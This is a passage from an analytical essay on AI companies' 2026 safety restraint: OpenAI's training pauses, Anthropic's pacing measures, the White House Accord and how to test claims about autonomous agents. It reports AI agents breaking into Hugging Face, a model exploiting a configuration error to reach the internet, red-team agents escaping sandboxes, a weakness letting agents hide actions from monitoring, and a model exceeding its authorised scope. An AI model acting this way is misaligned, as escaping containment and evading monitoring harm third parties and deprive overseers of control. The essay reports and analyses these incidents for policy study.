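Companies have also fallen short on some newer promises. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies do let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A company has more secrets to protect when its rivals are close, so here too competition makes the promise harder to keep.

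### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the company paused training of its powerful models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though smaller-scale training and tests continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates needs about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored.

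Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it. On that assumption, a rival that skipped monitoring and spent the computing power on research would go about 10% faster and be roughly five weeks ahead after a year. That is a real disadvantage for a company that keeps monitoring, but the company could survive it.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used.

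OpenAI also changed how it trains agents. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that frontier models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI has kept this restriction since the pause ended.

How well the repairs work is uncertain. In an earlier pilot review, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

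OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its own models that summer.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* notes that the common limits might need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back.

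ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed development needed to slow down. But agreement between two companies falls well short of Gan's common rule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* three steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it could still use it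 for safety research.

Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and thinks self-regulation can't be enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he says, as translated in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become instead.

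Amodei calls the six weeks Anthropic is giving up "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model can continue doing research while the new one waits.

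Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that no outsider can check the delay, since only Anthropic knows when it meant to start. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, as a risk to its business, before it listed its shares on 19 November. It also released new models ten days before the listing. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

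The investor document is better evidence than the essay, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to warn shareholders that its safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, the US president and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

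The companies have since agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the end of January.

Gan applies his model to the accord and concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. If every company used 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also race harder. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

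The accord might have more effect through the courts. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If a court held a careless company liable for failing to do what its competitors do, the accord would make carelessness more expensive, which is the kind of pressure Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

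### Preventing agents or protecting the product?

Restraint counts as deliberate prevention only if it goes beyond what makes the product sell, and most of these measures had commercial motives as well:

| Measure | What it restricted | Commercial reason to do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Another break-in could bring lawsuits and regulation |
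| Training without live internet | What agents can reach while they learn | The same |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of one training run | Better security makes the model harder to steal |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new model to improve its successors | Little, apart from reputation |
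| The White House accord | No specific degree of autonomy | Audits reassure customers and government |

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of protecting the product, and it supports the view that customers' needs restrain companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the clearest case of deliberate prevention, because it keeps the company's best model out of the most valuable research and no customer asked for it. Training offline falls somewhere between the two, because agents that never practise on the live internet may be worse at using it. OpenAI accepted that risk, but it also had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

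None of the measures specifically targeted distant goals. Most delay or contain a model, and none stops the company from building a more autonomous one later. OpenAI still plans an automated AI researcher for March 2028. So the restraint that has survived competition has mostly affected when such systems arrive.

### Testing a claim about what would happen otherwise

The claim in step 5 predicts what companies and armies will build if nobody prevents it, and in 2026 several people were trying to prevent it. If autonomous agents with distant goals fail to spread, that alone won't show whether prevention worked, as a defender of the claim could argue, or nobody wanted them, as a critic could.

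Suppose someone gives the claim a 50% probability. A company whose restraint is binding has, say, a 10% chance of releasing a month-long autonomous agent in the next two years, whether or not the claim is true. Whatever that company does, the probability of the claim should stay at 50%. An unrestrained company of equal ability might have an 80% chance of releasing one if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If that company releases one, the probability of the claim rises to 73%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 22%.

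When people make sacrifices to delay more autonomous AI, that suggests there is some pressure to build it, because nobody needs to hold back a product that has no appeal. This indirect evidence supports step 3 a little. The evidence is weak if the restraint requires little sacrifice or wins praise from investors and officials. Most of the measures also slowed AI progress as a whole, so we can't use them to judge how much pressure there is for autonomy in particular.

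The best test would therefore involve companies that can build capable agents but invest little in safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Not everyone shares the caution, then, but the survey doesn't show that the careless programmes can compete. A careless company that sells no long-running agents because its models are too weak has failed at step 1, so it is not evidence about step 5.

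Open-weight agents come closer to testing whether customers want more autonomy than cautious companies offer. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and remove the limits it came with, and no company can later withdraw the copies. Early users of OpenClaw often gave their agents access to their email and passwords, which suggests that some people do want more autonomy. But enthusiasts aren't typical customers, and OpenClaw could run on models from companies that invest in safety, so those companies' precautions could still have affected the result.

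Open publication might also change the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private. An open-weight market therefore wouldn't necessarily show what happens under the competitive pressure that step 3 describes.

A fair comparison would follow cautious and careless makers of equally capable agents for a couple of years as they sold to the same kinds of customer. If the careless makers removed approvals and took customers from the cautious ones, step 3 would look right. Narayanan and Kapoor would look right if the careless makers kept approvals because buyers insisted on them. Step 4 would still need a separate test of the agents' own goals.
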